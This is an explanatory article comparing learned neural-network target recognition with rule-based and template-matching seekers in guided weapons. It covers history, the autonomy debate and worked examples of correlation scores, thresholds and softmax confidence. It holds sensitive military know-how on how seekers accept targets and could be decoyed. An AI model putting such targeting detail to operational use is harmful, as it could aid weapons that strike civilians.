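# Deep-learning target recognition compared with rule-based and template-matching weapon seekers

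## What a weapon seeker does and why the method of recognition is disputed

A seeker is the part of a guided weapon that finds a target and supplies the data for steering towards it. It combines a sensor, which may be a camera, heat detector, radar or underwater microphone, with the processing of the sensor's data. Missiles, torpedoes and one-way attack drones can all carry one. Engineers call any algorithm that detects and classifies targets in the data automatic target recognition (ATR). For decades they wrote the recognition rules by hand or stored reference signatures of the objects they expected the weapon to encounter. Some newer weapons use neural networks, which learn their rules from labelled examples. Engineers, lawyers and campaigners disagree about whether this change produces a more accurate weapon in the same role or a different kind of weapon.

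*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) describes the German Zaunkönig ("Wren") torpedo of the Second World War as one of the first homing munitions. The torpedo ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered towards a ship using only the noise of its propeller.

### From detection to steering

A seeker must acquire the target and guide the weapon to a point where the warhead can work, according to *Close Integration of Weapon and Targeting Sensors* (2005), a paper by Britton, Manchanda and Salmond from the British defence research company QinetiQ. Acquisition has several steps. A radar seeker over the sea, for example, detects an echo by separating it from the clutter of waves and coastline. It tracks the echo from one moment to the next while ship and missile both move, and classifies it as a type of ship, such as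 a frigate or tanker. If several echoes qualify, the software ranks them and keeps the top one. The seeker then passes the direction of that object to the weapon's controls to steer it.

Many seekers skip steps. A drone that follows a patch of video its operator has marked is doing visual tracking. It tracks and steers, but nothing on board identifies what the patch shows. In a simple heat-seeking missile, detection and classification are nearly the same step, because anything hot enough counts as a target.

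A rule-based seeker accepts a target when measured properties, such as heat, size or speed, fall within limits that engineers have set. Defensive guns on warships work this way, firing at incoming objects with a certain speed and heading.

Template matching scores how closely part of the sensor image resembles a stored reference image or signature. The Norwegian Naval Strike Missile, for example, carries a library of ship silhouettes and heat models that operators build from photographs, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's 2017 survey, *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*.

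A learned classifier is a neural network that gets its decision rule from labelled examples. Engineers choose the examples and the network's structure, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels.

Britton and colleagues hold that all target acquisition algorithms compare attributes the seeker measures with values defined before the weapon is used. A trained network partly fits that description, because its parameters are also normally fixed before launch. Unlike a rule or a template, however, its millions of fitted parameters do not come with attributes an engineer can name, such as height, temperature or outline.

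### Who picks the target

Some weapons lock on before launch. The crew points the seeker at a chosen object, and the seeker is already tracking it when the weapon leaves. Others lock on after launch, often because the target is beyond the seeker's range. These weapons fly part of the way before the seeker switches on.

When a weapon locks on after launch, a person has often still chosen the target. Scharre and Horowitz, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, give the example of a pilot who fires at an enemy aircraft too far away to see. The missile flies to a point in space and activates its seeker there, with no data on the particular aircraft. But the pilot has timed and aimed the shot so that only the intended aircraft should be in the seeker's field of view. The pilot can do this because the seeker covers a small area and the missile's flight is short.

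An operator might see an enemy frigate and fire a missile at it. The seeker then switches on near the frigate, finds a ship where the operator said one would be, and corrects the missile's aim. Alternatively, the operator might know only that a frigate is somewhere in a stretch of sea, and send the missile there to find it. Suppose the missile comes upon a frigate, a tanker and a fishing boat. No person has selected any of the three, so the seeker's recognition software determines which one the missile hits. A recognition error in the first case will usually waste the missile, but in the second it can sink the tanker.

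A weapon can move from one case to the other in mid-flight. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, describes the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the 1980s in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). A crew fired it along the bearing of an enemy ship, whose range they had estimated. If the missile found nothing at that range, it began a radar search of the whole area the ship could have reached since launch. Work classes the missile as autonomous. The US Navy never used it in combat and has since retired it.

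This contrast leads to the working definition of an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Official definitions vary in wording, but most centre on "select and engage". Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that there is no authoritative account of what selecting a target involves. An operator names a category, such as enemy frigates, and the machine finds an instance of it. If selection covers both acts, then even the searching missile does only part of the selecting.

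Other writers take the opposite view and argue that any homing weapon selects targets because it has a seeker. Scharre and Horowitz reply that autonomous weapons would then be nearly three-quarters of a century old and the debate would be pointless. They reserve the term "autonomous weapon" for weapons that engage targets no person has specifically chosen. Their definition is more useful because, unlike the broader one, it separates the two frigate cases.

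A weapon can select its own targets without machine learning. Scharre and Horowitz compare two weapons that both home on the emissions of enemy radars. The American HARM missile stays in the air for about four and a half minutes, so a crew has to fire it at a radar they already know about. The Israeli Harpy can fly for at least 2.7 hours and circle over an area until a radar comes on. The Harpy selects its own target because of its endurance and the way its users employ it, and its sensor and algorithm need not be more sophisticated than HARM's.

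So the question of who picks the target and the question of how the seeker recognises it can vary separately:

| | A person picks the object | The weapon searches for one |
|---|---|---|
| Rules or templates | Wren torpedo, HARM | Harpy, Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile |
| Learned classifier | A missile that uses a trained network to stay on the ship its crew chose | A loitering munition that checks one image after another for tanks |

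### Better component or different weapon

People who regard learned perception as a better component say that only the columns of that table matter. Scharre and Horowitz distinguish three meanings of "autonomy": the relationship between person and machine, the machine's complexity, and the kind of task it performs. A seeker can become much more complex while a person still chooses the target. They argue that a weapon that uses target recognition to make sure it hits only what a person chose remains semi-autonomous, however advanced the recognition is.

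Better recognition can make a weapon follow its user's choice of target more closely. Britton and colleagues expected rules of engagement to shift from "engage a valid target" to "engage the nominated target", and they designed their system for that shift. The launching force sends the weapon a map of the objects around the target, the seeker builds its own map, and the software works out which object is most likely the nominated target.

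There is also a humanitarian argument on this side. Work cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan which found that misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties caused by US forces, and that human operators made most of those mistakes. He expects AI to reduce them. Horowitz, who later oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote its directive on autonomous weapons, made a related case in a 2026 interview with Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. He said that an older radar-homing missile will hit a radar even if it is on the roof of a school, while a newer munition might carry an image classifier trained on Russian tanks and ignore everything else. Horowitz would judge the newer munition as he would any weapon, by whether it performs at least as well as those already in service.

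Opponents of this view can accept all of this, including that an air force could put a neural network into an old missile and use it exactly as before. Their claim is about what militaries will do once recognition improves, and how much anyone can know about the result. Automated weapons have so far mostly engaged things that are military by nature, such as missiles and warplanes, in places with few civilians. Sari expects machine learning to extend autonomous targeting to more kinds of target in more kinds of environment. *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (Stop Killer Robots, 2022) reports that target types, area covered and time in the air are already increasing, and lists neural networks among the advances behind better target recognition.

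An older concern is how well people can understand deep networks. SIPRI noted in 2017 that people can observe a network's inputs and outputs but struggle to understand the process in between, so they cannot easily tell how it will treat data unlike its training data. At that time, SIPRI found learned target recognition only in experimental research, but it has since moved beyond that stage.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) defends autonomous weapons by arguing that the law of war mainly regulates how forces use weapons and rarely condemns the technology itself. An anti-tank weapon that recognises vehicles by their signature may strike heavy construction machinery by mistake, but such failures are "fairly predictable", so a commander can take them into account when deciding where to use the weapon. The argument is good for signature-based weapons, but it applies to learned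 seekers only if their mistakes are about as foreseeable, which is an empirical question.

The history of LOCAAS also challenges the view that deep learning makes a seeker a different kind of weapon. The United States developed this small munition after the 1991 Gulf War to search an area for missile launchers and attack anything whose signature matched its target library. It passed its tests, but Work reports that defence leaders never fielded it because they feared unintended attacks, particularly as the search grew wider or longer. Their fear was about the search, and the recogniser was an ordinary pattern-matcher. The case could also support the opposite conclusion, because if doubts about recognition kept such weapons out of service, a recogniser that people trust more may bring them into service.

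### Four tests of a different kind of weapon

"A different kind of weapon" can mean several things, and four tests separate them.

The first question is whether learned perception leads a force to give the weapon a choice that a person used to make, because the definition of an autonomous weapon depends on the weapon's role. If crews had always fired a certain missile at ships they could see, and began sending it out to search once it had a learned classifier, that would be good evidence of a change in role. If the crews still choose the ship, the role is the same. Inspecting the hardware can't show which has happened, and Scharre and Horowitz insist on examining doctrine and procedures alongside the technical specification. It is also hard to attribute a change to learned perception, since new weapons often gain endurance and better data links in the same years as better software.

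Earlier findings provide a baseline for judging whether targets and settings have changed. SIPRI found in 2017 that most recognition software could handle only large, well-defined military objects. It often identified tanks by shape and height, and submarines by sound. Robotic sentry guns were the only weapons that used such software to detect people, and they could not tell a soldier from a civilian. Stop Killer Robots notes that the older sensor-triggered weapons were also largely defensive and often fixed in place. Weapons in service would show a change if they accepted targets outside this set, or sought the same targets in towns and woodland where older seekers did not work well. A laboratory classifier that separates twenty vehicle types shows only that such a weapon is possible.

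If a learned seeker makes the same errors as a template matcher but half as often, it is only a better component. To find a difference in kind, experimenters would run both on the same sensor data, change one condition at a time and compare which inputs each gets wrong. Handcrafted recognisers also make errors. SIPRI cites a review in which they worked reliably in good weather against plain backgrounds, but produced many more false detections when either condition was not met. The claim that a learned seeker makes a different kind of weapon requires evidence that it fails for reasons that would not affect a template matcher, or that it fails where a person would see nothing odd.

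Once its designers have frozen it after training, a neural network classifier ordinarily returns the same output for the same input. It is commonly misunderstood as behaving at random or continuing to learn in flight. SIPRI treats learning after deployment as an additional hazard. A frozen network's behavior is still hard to predict before use, because testers can try only a small share of the scenes it might meet, and it has no short list of limits from which they could work out the rest. Assessing this problem would require a record of how well trials before deployment predicted results in unfamiliar conditions, for both learned and handcrafted seekers. If the predictions were equally good for both, the black-box objection would lose most of its force.

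The four answers can differ. Adding a neural network to a missile that crews still aim by eye might not change its role or targets, but it could change how the missile fails and what its testers can guarantee. The Harpy's role is to search for targets, and it does so without machine learning.

### What evidence exists

Public evidence on these tests includes engineering papers, benchmark comparisons, trials with altered scenes and decoys, the combat record of older missiles, observation of drones in the war in Ukraine, certification rules and legal texts. Operational data are the weakest part of this evidence. SIPRI found that governments often classify the images developers use to train and test target recognition, and that the rules weapons use to rank targets are usually secret too. The maker of the Naval Strike Missile says the chance of an inadvertent attack on a civilian ship is close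 to zero, but SIPRI had no public test data to compare with that figure. As a result, the carefully controlled comparisons tend to use public image sets and involve no weapon, while accounts of weapons in combat rarely include an error rate.

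## How rule-based and template-matching seekers recognise a target

Most public information about older seekers comes from test reports by US government offices and engineering articles by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which does research for the US Navy. These documents describe the seekers' computations, from following a bright spot to comparing a radar echo with stored data on ships.

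### Following a patch of contrast

The American Maverick missile, in service since 1972, has one of the simplest image seekers. In the television version, according to the US Air Force fact sheet *AGM-65 Maverick* (Air Combat Command, 2020), the missile's camera view appears on a cockpit screen. The pilot selects the target, centres cross hairs on it, locks on and launches.

Once the pilot has marked a point, the seeker looks for a sharp change in brightness inside a small window around it, called a gate. The gate stops bright objects elsewhere in the picture from pulling the seeker away. If the contrasting patch moves, the electronics measure how far and turn the camera to keep up, and the missile steers to follow the camera. Newer television versions steer for the centroid (middle) of the patch, according to Air Combat Command's *AGM-65 Maverick* (2022).

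The seeker can stay locked on to a tank or a bush, provided it stands out from its surroundings, so the pilot has to classify the target. In tests of the infrared version, the Air Force therefore measured how often pilots locked on to valid targets. A review for the US Senate by Congress's audit office, GAO (1983), describes one test site with two empty earth banks and a third filled with fuel containers, where only the fuel containers counted as a valid target.

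The seeker's own characteristic error is losing the patch, which testers call a breaklock. One of the Air Force's definitions of a breaklock was the gate drifting off the target without any action by the pilot. Infrared seekers are vulnerable to this because the contrast between warm and cool objects changes with the weather and the time of day. GAO quoted research that found the heat signatures of tanks varied more with conditions than between types of vehicle. The Air Force also rated its forecasts of the temperature difference between target and background as deficient.

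### Limits on heat, height and shape

If no pilot marks the target, the weapon needs a rule for recognising one. The Sensor Fuzed Weapon, an American cluster munition, scatters 40 small projectiles over a group of vehicles in an area the crew chooses. Each projectile scans the ground below with an infrared sensor that determines which vehicle it hits. In the original version, the rule was to fire at the heat source once the sensor detected a vehicle's infrared signature, according to DOT&E's *Sensor Fuzed Weapon (SFW)*, a 1998 report by the Pentagon's operational test office.

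Heat alone is an unreliable test, since some vehicles are cool and some hot objects are not vehicles. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Devastating Impact of Sensor Fuzed Weapons* reported that the Air Force added a laser range finder so that the projectile could also detect a target by its height. DOT&E expected the extra sensor to improve performance against cooler targets. One plausible reason is that a height check lets designers lower the heat threshold without treating every warm patch of ground as a target. The BONUS artillery munition works similarly. Its maker, BAE Systems, says it combines infrared signals at several wavelengths with signals from a profile sensor to separate "combat-worthy targets from false targets".

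A later Pentagon report, *Sensor Fuzed Weapon (SFW)*, says the projectile fires "upon detecting a valid target". In the Maverick trials, a valid target was an object on the test planners' list, which a pilot had to recognise. For the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, the phrase can only mean an object whose measurements pass the limits, so a bus with a warm engine might qualify. The intended targets are massed tanks and other self-propelled vehicles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In an armoured column, most objects that pass are military, so much of the rule's accuracy comes from where the crew uses the weapon.

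*A Low Cost Gun Launched Seeker Concept Design for Naval Fire Support* (Maurer, Rogala and colleagues, 2001) proposed a longer set of rules. An observer would find and classify a target on land, and a naval gun would fire a guided shell towards it. The shell's infrared seeker would then have a few seconds to pick out the target. One procedure divided the image into regions by brightness and discarded those of the wrong size. Another traced outlines and looked for straight edges that join, because tanks, bunkers and bridges tend to have them and natural objects mostly do not.

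The engineers tested the software on 120 images simulating an approach to an air defence site. The brightness procedure found the radar antenna, which was the intended target, along with some hot reflections from buildings. It missed the buildings themselves. The engineers could trace this to the size limit, because the buildings had merged with the background into a single region that exceeded it. The edge procedure found the main buildings but missed the antenna. Further rules about shape removed the reflections.

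This example shows how easily engineers can trace an error in a rule-based seeker. It is weak evidence of how well the rules would work elsewhere, because Maurer and colleagues had not tested them on an extensive set of images. The shell could not manoeuvre far enough to search a wide area, so they planned for the seeker to "default to any man-made object it can find" if it did not find its intended target. In that case, a handwritten rule would have overridden the observer's choice of a specific target.

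### Matching a stored picture of the ground

The Tomahawk cruise missile uses two template-matching systems to find its own position. Terrain Contour Matching (TERCOM) measures the height of the ground under the missile and compares the rises and falls with a stored height map. The Digital Scene Matching Area Correlator (DSMAC) photographs the ground and compares the photograph with a stored picture. Neither system recognises the target. Mission planners have already chosen and located it, and the missile corrects its course to fly there.

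DSMAC is still useful evidence because *Image Processing for Tomahawk Scene Matching* (Irani and Christ, 1994) explains in unusual detail how this template matcher works aboard a real weapon. The simplest way to compare two pictures is to subtract one from the other, pixel by pixel, and average the squared differences. This works poorly when the pictures come from different cameras in different light, and a reconnaissance picture may be months older than the one the missile takes.

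DSMAC turns every pixel in the missile's picture and the stored map black or white, depending on whether it is darker or lighter than the average brightness around it. It then tries the missile's picture at every position on the map and counts the pixels that match. Two unrelated pictures match on about half their pixels by chance, so the right position has to match on clearly more than 50%.

Sometimes a wrong position gets the highest count. To guard against this, the older version of DSMAC took three pictures in a row and accepted a position only if at least two results fitted the missile's known motion. The newer version shifts the results to allow for that motion and adds them together. Chance matches average out, so the true position can emerge even if each picture alone would have been too poor to reveal it.

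### Normalised cross-correlation

The textbook score for template matching is normalised cross-correlation. It deals with changes in lighting without reducing the picture to black and white. Write $t_i$ for the brightness of each pixel in the template and $p_i$ for the matching pixel in a piece of the image, with $\bar{t}$ and $\bar{p}$ for their averages. The score is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (t_i-\bar{t})(p_i-\bar{p})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i-\bar{t})^2 \; \sum_i (p_i-\bar{p})^2}}$$

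Subtracting the averages removes differences in overall brightness, and dividing by the denominator removes differences in contrast. The score lies between −1 and 1, where 1 means the two patterns are the same.

Suppose a nine-pixel template shows a bright horizontal bar. Each pixel in the top and bottom rows has a brightness of 20, and each pixel in the middle row has a brightness of 50. The average is 30, so the six dark pixels differ from it by −10 and the three bright ones by 20. The squares of those differences add up to 1,800. The table compares this template with four pieces of an image.

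| What the camera sees | Pixel rows | Top of the formula | Bottom of the formula | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same bar in stronger light | 50 50 50 / 110 110 110 / 50 50 50 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 1 |
| The bar turned by 90 degrees | 20 50 20 / 20 50 20 / 20 50 20 | 0 | 1,800 | 0 |
| The bar twice as thick | 20 20 20 / 50 50 50 / 50 50 50 | 900 | 1,800 | 0.5 |
| A dark bar on a bright background | 50 50 50 / 20 20 20 / 50 50 50 | −1,800 | 1,800 | −1 |

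The stronger light does not change the score, but a change of angle or size lowers it. Real templates have many more pixels and can tolerate small turns.

The dark bar matters for infrared seekers because a tank that is warmer than the surrounding grass in the afternoon may be cooler than the grass at another time, which reverses the pattern. In between, the difference can fall to zero, which Maurer and colleagues call thermal crossover, leaving hardly any pattern to match. For much the same reason, Maverick crews wanted forecasts of whether a target would look hotter or colder than its background.

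A score of 1 also does not prove that the seeker has found the right object, because a pale fence rail across dark grass would match the bar perfectly.

Irani and Christ measured how much errors of angle and scale reduced the match between DSMAC's pictures and its reference. They took pictures recorded on test flights, corrected the geometry by computer and compared them with the reference again. The share of matching pixels rose by about seven percentage points. For one scene, the planning software had predicted an average loss of 2%, but the actual average was 8%.

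### Libraries and the difficulty of telling ships apart

Because the score falls when an object turns or changes size, a seeker needs many templates of each vehicle or ship it has to recognise. Suppose one template works for a 10-degree range of headings. A single vehicle then needs 36 templates, or 180 if it can appear at five different sizes. A library of ten vehicles would hold 1,800 templates, and would need more to allow for a turned turret or an open hatch.

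An alternative is to transform the template during the search. *Detection and Recognition of 3-D Targets* (Murphy, Rodriguez and Peterson, 2013) describes template matching software that searches a set of transformations for the one that makes the stored object fit the image. This saves memory but adds computation, which the missile may have only seconds to finish.

Recognising a target can be hard even when the list of possible targets is short. Boone and Steinberg (1988), in *Signal Processing for Missile Guidance*, describe APL's work on a missile that meets several warships at sea and has to pick out a valuable one from less important ones. They found this "surprisingly difficult" even though the problem is "closed-set", meaning that every ship the missile might meet is already in its target library.

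The radar on anti-ship missiles of that time produced a range profile, a graph of how strongly the ship reflects at each distance from the missile, rather than a picture of the ship. A ship seen end-on stretches across many distance steps and gives a detailed profile. When the ship was side-on, it covered only a few steps, and conventional classifiers became much less accurate. A ship's motion also changes the profile. Boone and Steinberg show profiles of one retired US warship that differ substantially over 16 seconds.

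One proposed test measures how sensitive a classifier is to viewing angle. Engineers would train the classifier on a ship seen from one angle, test it at angles increasingly far from that one, and record how wide an arc it could cover while staying about 90% correct. A wider arc would mean that the classifier was less sensitive to angle and that the missile could store fewer signatures.

Boone and Steinberg explain that an infrared seeker detects a ship at the greatest distance when each pixel covers an area about as large as the ship, but needs much smaller pixels to classify it. A sensor built for long-range detection is therefore poor at telling ships apart unless further processing compensates.

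Engineers usually record a classifier's results in a confusion matrix, a table that shows how often it gives each possible answer for each type of ship. Boone and Steinberg could not yet say how much worse one kind of mistake was than another, so they judged classifiers by the average share of correct answers. That average can hide serious mistakes. Two classifiers might both be right 80% of the time, but one might confuse two kinds of enemy frigate while the other mistakes tankers for frigates.

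In a 1988 paper, researchers compared three types of classifier on radar profiles of several warships: a statistical classifier, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a small neural network. The nearest-neighbour classifier gave each new profile the label of the most similar stored example, much as a template library does. The researchers hoped the neural network would cope better with changes of angle. It looked promising in some cases, but they drew no firm conclusion because they had not yet optimised the method and had tried it on very few ships. The case for learned recognition in missiles therefore dates back to at least that year, and it began as a proposal for a better component.

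### The acceptance threshold

Some part of an image always matches the template best, even if the image shows an empty field. A template-matching seeker that has to reject empty scenes therefore needs an acceptance threshold, the minimum match score at which it treats an object as a target. A rule-based seeker's limits on heat, height or size serve the same purpose.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose real targets score 0.8 on average, clutter scores 0.3 on average, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15. These numbers are invented, but any two overlapping groups behave similarly.

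| Threshold | Real targets missed | False alarms per 1,000 pieces of clutter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 9% | 23 |
| 0.7 | 25% | 4 |
| 0.8 | 50% | 0.4 |

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. To reduce both, engineers have to widen the gap between target and non-target scores, for example with a better sensor or an additional measurement such as height.

The number of false alarms also depends on how many objects the weapon examines. With the threshold at 0.7, a missile that switches on close to a chosen ship and sees five other objects has about a 2% chance of a false alarm. A weapon that searches a wide area and examines 10,000 pieces of clutter would produce about 38 false alarms, so a recogniser and threshold that are acceptable for the missile can be dangerous for the wide-area weapon. This helps to explain why defence leaders worried more about LOCAAS as its search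 grew wider or longer.

The best threshold depends on which error does more harm. A miss usually wastes a munition, while a false alarm may kill someone or, in DSMAC's case, send the missile off course. In the older version of DSMAC, planners set the threshold for each mission after estimating how well the map would match.

### What engineers can read and what they must measure

An engineer with access to a rule-based or template-matching seeker can inspect its templates, limits and threshold, and work out the score for a given image by hand. This makes some failures predictable without a test. Software that requires straight edges will miss a target under loose netting, and a minimum heat limit will exclude a vehicle that has cooled down. Opponents who learn the limits can also use them to design decoys.

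Planners could foresee some DSMAC failures without flying a missile over the area. Irani and Christ compared reconnaissance pictures of a city with many trees, taken before and after the leaves fell, and found that a DSMAC map made in summer was unlikely to match reliably in winter. The planners could then make a new map.

A seeker's design is not enough to predict how often it will accept clutter or reject real targets, because those rates also depend on the conditions it operates in. Such predictions can be badly wrong. DSMAC's reliability forecasts used a model in which any pixel had at least a 50% chance of matching the map, but Irani and Christ found areas on test flights where the pixels never matched.

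Engineers can also change a seeker's thresholds without fixing the problem, as happened with the infrared Maverick. During its trials, a battlefield condition, which censors removed from the public report, was causing the seeker to lose its lock on targets. The contractor changed thresholds in the seeker, but GAO reports that the remaining tests showed no improvement. The Air Force also planned to test the seeker in bad weather from a tower, but gave up after three months of poor data. When the main operational trials ended in 1982, the Air Force still did not know the missile's limits in rain, snow and fog.

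## How a neural network recognises a target

Neural networks for images usually begin with an operation very close to template matching. The software slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across the picture. At each position it multiplies each filter number by the brightness of the pixel beneath it and adds up the results. The filter numbers are among the network's weights, the values that training adjusts.

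A filter in a neural network multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds the results. If a three-by-three filter has weights of −1 in its top and bottom rows and 2 in its middle row, a bright horizontal bar with rows of brightness 20, 50 and 20 gives a total of 180. The total rises to 360 in stronger light, with rows of 50, 110 and 50, and falls to 0 if the original bar is turned by 90 degrees. Normalised cross-correlation, with the original bar as its template, gives 1 for the bar in either light and 0 for the turned bar. Demir and Akagündüz (2020), in *Filter design for small target detection on infrared imagery using normalized-cross-correlation layer*, built a network layer that performs normalised cross-correlation. Without the normalisation, this layer is identical to an ordinary convolutional layer, the standard building block of image networks.

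A simple template matcher stops once it has scored how well the image matches a template. A network applies many filters, usually replaces negative outputs with zero, and passes the results to another layer of filters. Later layers can therefore respond to combinations of features, such as two edges that meet at a corner. The last layer produces one score for each type of object in the target library.

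A classifier labels a picture that already centres on one object, while a detector also has to find the objects in a wider scene. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how older radar systems divided this work into three stages. The software first discarded obviously empty background, then rejected clutter that looked like a target, and then classified what was left. Some neural detectors do all of this in a single pass.

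### From scores to a decision

Many classifiers convert their scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax. If $s_i$ is the score for type $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The numerator of the formula makes every score positive, and the denominator adds up these values for all the types, so the probabilities must sum to one. The table shows three sets of scores from a network that can only classify targets as tanks, trucks or cars.

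| Scores for tank, truck and car | Tank | Truck | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 4, 2, 0 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| −8, −9, −10 | 67% | 24% | 9% |

Doubling the scores leaves the ranking unchanged but raises the confidence in "tank" from 67% to 87%. (The second row adds up to 101% because of rounding.) The percentages therefore depend partly on the scale of the scores, and a label given 87% confidence may be correct much less than 87% of the time.

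The third row has much lower scores than the first but the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the gaps between scores. A tractor might score low as a tank, a truck and a car, and still be classified as a tank with 67% probability. The network has no output for "none of these", and with three types, at least one must get a probability of a third or more. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, calls this the closed set assumption: training a model on cats and dogs implicitly assumes that no other classes exist.

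A seeker can reject objects whose highest probability is below a threshold, which the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes as a common technique. It works only if unfamiliar objects get low probabilities, and they often don't. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) cites studies that found softmax probabilities unreliable for spotting unknown types. A template matcher has a small advantage here because it scores each template separately, so all its scores can be low when nothing in its library matches well. A lookalike, such as the fence rail that matches the bar template, can still pass.

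Valdenegro-Toro describes classifiers that, instead of using softmax, give each type an independent probability, so all the probabilities can be low at once. Detectors are also trained on pictures of background, so they learn to report nothing in an empty field. Neither approach guarantees a low score for a kind of object that was missing from the training pictures.

### Training and freezing the weights

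The weights usually start as random numbers. Engineers show the network a labelled picture and compare its output with the label. If the picture shows a truck and the network gives the probabilities in the first row of the table, "tank" is 67 percentage points too high, "truck" 76 points too low and "car" 9 points too high. The training software works backwards through the layers to calculate how each weight contributed to these errors, then changes each weight slightly to reduce them. It repeats this for every picture in the collection, usually many times.

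The training label assigns 100% to the right type and zero to the others. Softmax outputs never reach those values exactly, so training can keep pushing the scores apart even after the network has the right answer. Valdenegro-Toro cites these all-or-nothing labels as one reason standard networks produce poor confidence estimates.

Engineers hold back some images from training to test whether the network can recognise targets in pictures it hasn't seen. In *YOLOatr*, Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on thermal videos of a tank, another armoured vehicle, a pickup truck and an SUV, which the US Army had collected in a desert. They used 70% of the images for training, 20% to check the network during development and 10% for the final test. Their measure was mean average precision, which is higher when a detector finds and correctly labels more objects with fewer false alarms.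 The detector scored 99.6% at the distances used in training, which went up to 2.5 kilometres, but only 37.7% at 3 kilometres.

The first figure probably overstates the detector's performance. The images were frames from one-minute videos, and neighbouring frames look almost the same, so some test images may have been near copies of training images. The second figure ranged from 62% for the tank to 16% for the pickup. Safdar and colleagues suggest that the tank's size and heat made it easier to recognise at a distance.

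When testing is complete, engineers freeze the weights and copy them into the weapon. They can still use new data to produce a new version between missions. A network can also learn while in use. Wu Zhijian (2026), in *人工智能擦亮“千里眼”*, an article in the Chinese military's newspaper, describes radars that would train during combat and adjust their own parameters to counter jamming. The article is about radar in general and names no missile that does this.

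Some trackers without a neural network change during use. Chen, Hong and Tao (2015) explain in *An Experimental Survey on Correlation Filter-based Tracking* that many of them refit their filter to the target's latest appearance as the video runs. Such a tracker can follow a vehicle as it turns, but it may also gradually adapt to the wrong object. A missile could therefore carry both a neural network that stays fixed in flight and an older kind of tracker that keeps updating.

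### How the two methods compare

| | Rules and templates | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criterion | Engineers write the limits or choose the reference pictures | Engineers choose the examples, labels and network design, and training fits the criterion |
| Where the weapon stores it | In a list of limits or a library with separate entries | In weights that the target types largely share |
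| What engineers can inspect | Each limit, template and score, most of which have a plain meaning | Every weight and score, but few weights have a meaning anyone can name |
| How engineers change it | They edit a limit or add a template | They retrain with new examples and then test every type again |

Adding a template to a template-matching seeker can cause new false matches, but it does not change the scores of the existing templates. Retraining a neural network to recognise a new truck, however, can change how it scores tanks. This difference matters most when a force needs a quick correction. Valdenegro-Toro notes that even repeating the same training on the same pictures usually produces different weights, because the random starting values differ.

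Demir and Akagündüz explain that neither their correlation filters nor ordinary convolutional networks handle rotation automatically, so they added rotated copies of their training images. These extra images mostly add to the computation needed to train the network, whereas rotated templates enlarge the library stored in the missile.

Partly hiding a target lowers its template score. If something as dark as the surroundings covers a third of the bright bar, the normalised cross-correlation score falls from 1 to 0.76. If it covers two-thirds, the score falls to 0.5. A seeker with a threshold of 0.7 would accept the first and reject the second. A network might recognise a half-hidden tank from its turret, especially if it trained on similar pictures, or it might depend on the part that is out of sight, so engineers have to test it. Template matching still has this problem even with filters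 that adapt in use. Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2025) report in *RAMCT* that correlation trackers for thermal video still perform poorly with hidden targets, cluttered backgrounds and changes of shape.

A rectangular template usually includes some ground around the vehicle, so a change of ground lowers its match score. A network can learn to ignore the ground if its training pictures show tanks in many settings, but if they show tanks only on sand, it may learn to treat sand as evidence of a tank. Demir and Akagündüz warn that a network with few examples can fit itself to the average brightness of an infrared scene, which may depend on the air temperature. An engineer writing a rule for tanks would be unlikely to introduce that dependence by accident.

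Engineers sometimes want the network to use the background. *Autonomous Target Acquisition (ATA) Tech Showcase* (Gray, 2023), a US Air Force Research Laboratory presentation, proposes using the surroundings to judge where a tank is likely to be. This would help the seeker ignore clutter in unlikely places, but it could also make it miss a tank parked somewhere unusual.

The methods still have much in common. Both normally stay fixed in flight and use a threshold, and both need data that resemble what the weapon will meet, which are hard to get for an enemy's vehicles. Gray describes making artificial training images from computer models of targets and reports that classifiers trained on them do worse with real sensor data. Templates made from the same computer models would have the same inaccuracies.

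### Designs that combine both methods

A weapon can use a neural network to pick out and label a target vehicle and a correlation tracker to follow it. If the network labels a tractor as a tank, the tracker will follow the tractor. The same two components can also be used in a weapon whose target is chosen by a person. The tracker follows that target, and the network searches for it only if the tracker loses it. A recognition error during that search could redirect the weapon to an object the person did not choose.

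Other designs combine the methods in a single calculation. According to Chen and colleagues, a template cut from a picture often responds strongly to the background as well as to the target. Engineers therefore began fitting correlation filters to examples of both. *Zero-Aliasing Correlation Filters for Object Recognition* (2014) describes filters trained to recognise eight vehicles in infrared video, using 20 pictures of the vehicle and 80 of background for each filter. Such a filter slides over an image as a template does, but its values come from training.

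Researchers then put correlation inside neural networks. *Synthetic data generation for end-to-end thermal infrared tracking* (2018) describes networks that contain a correlation filter, so that training adjusts the earlier layers to suit it. *A Review of Tracking, Prediction and Decision Making Methods for Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes trackers in which a network processes infrared images and several correlation filters use its output to estimate the target's position. Demir and Akagündüz instead trained a small network and then extracted its filters to use without the rest of the network. Zhou and colleagues found that deep networks for radar recognition similarly incorporate older statistical tests and physical models of how targets reflect radar waves.

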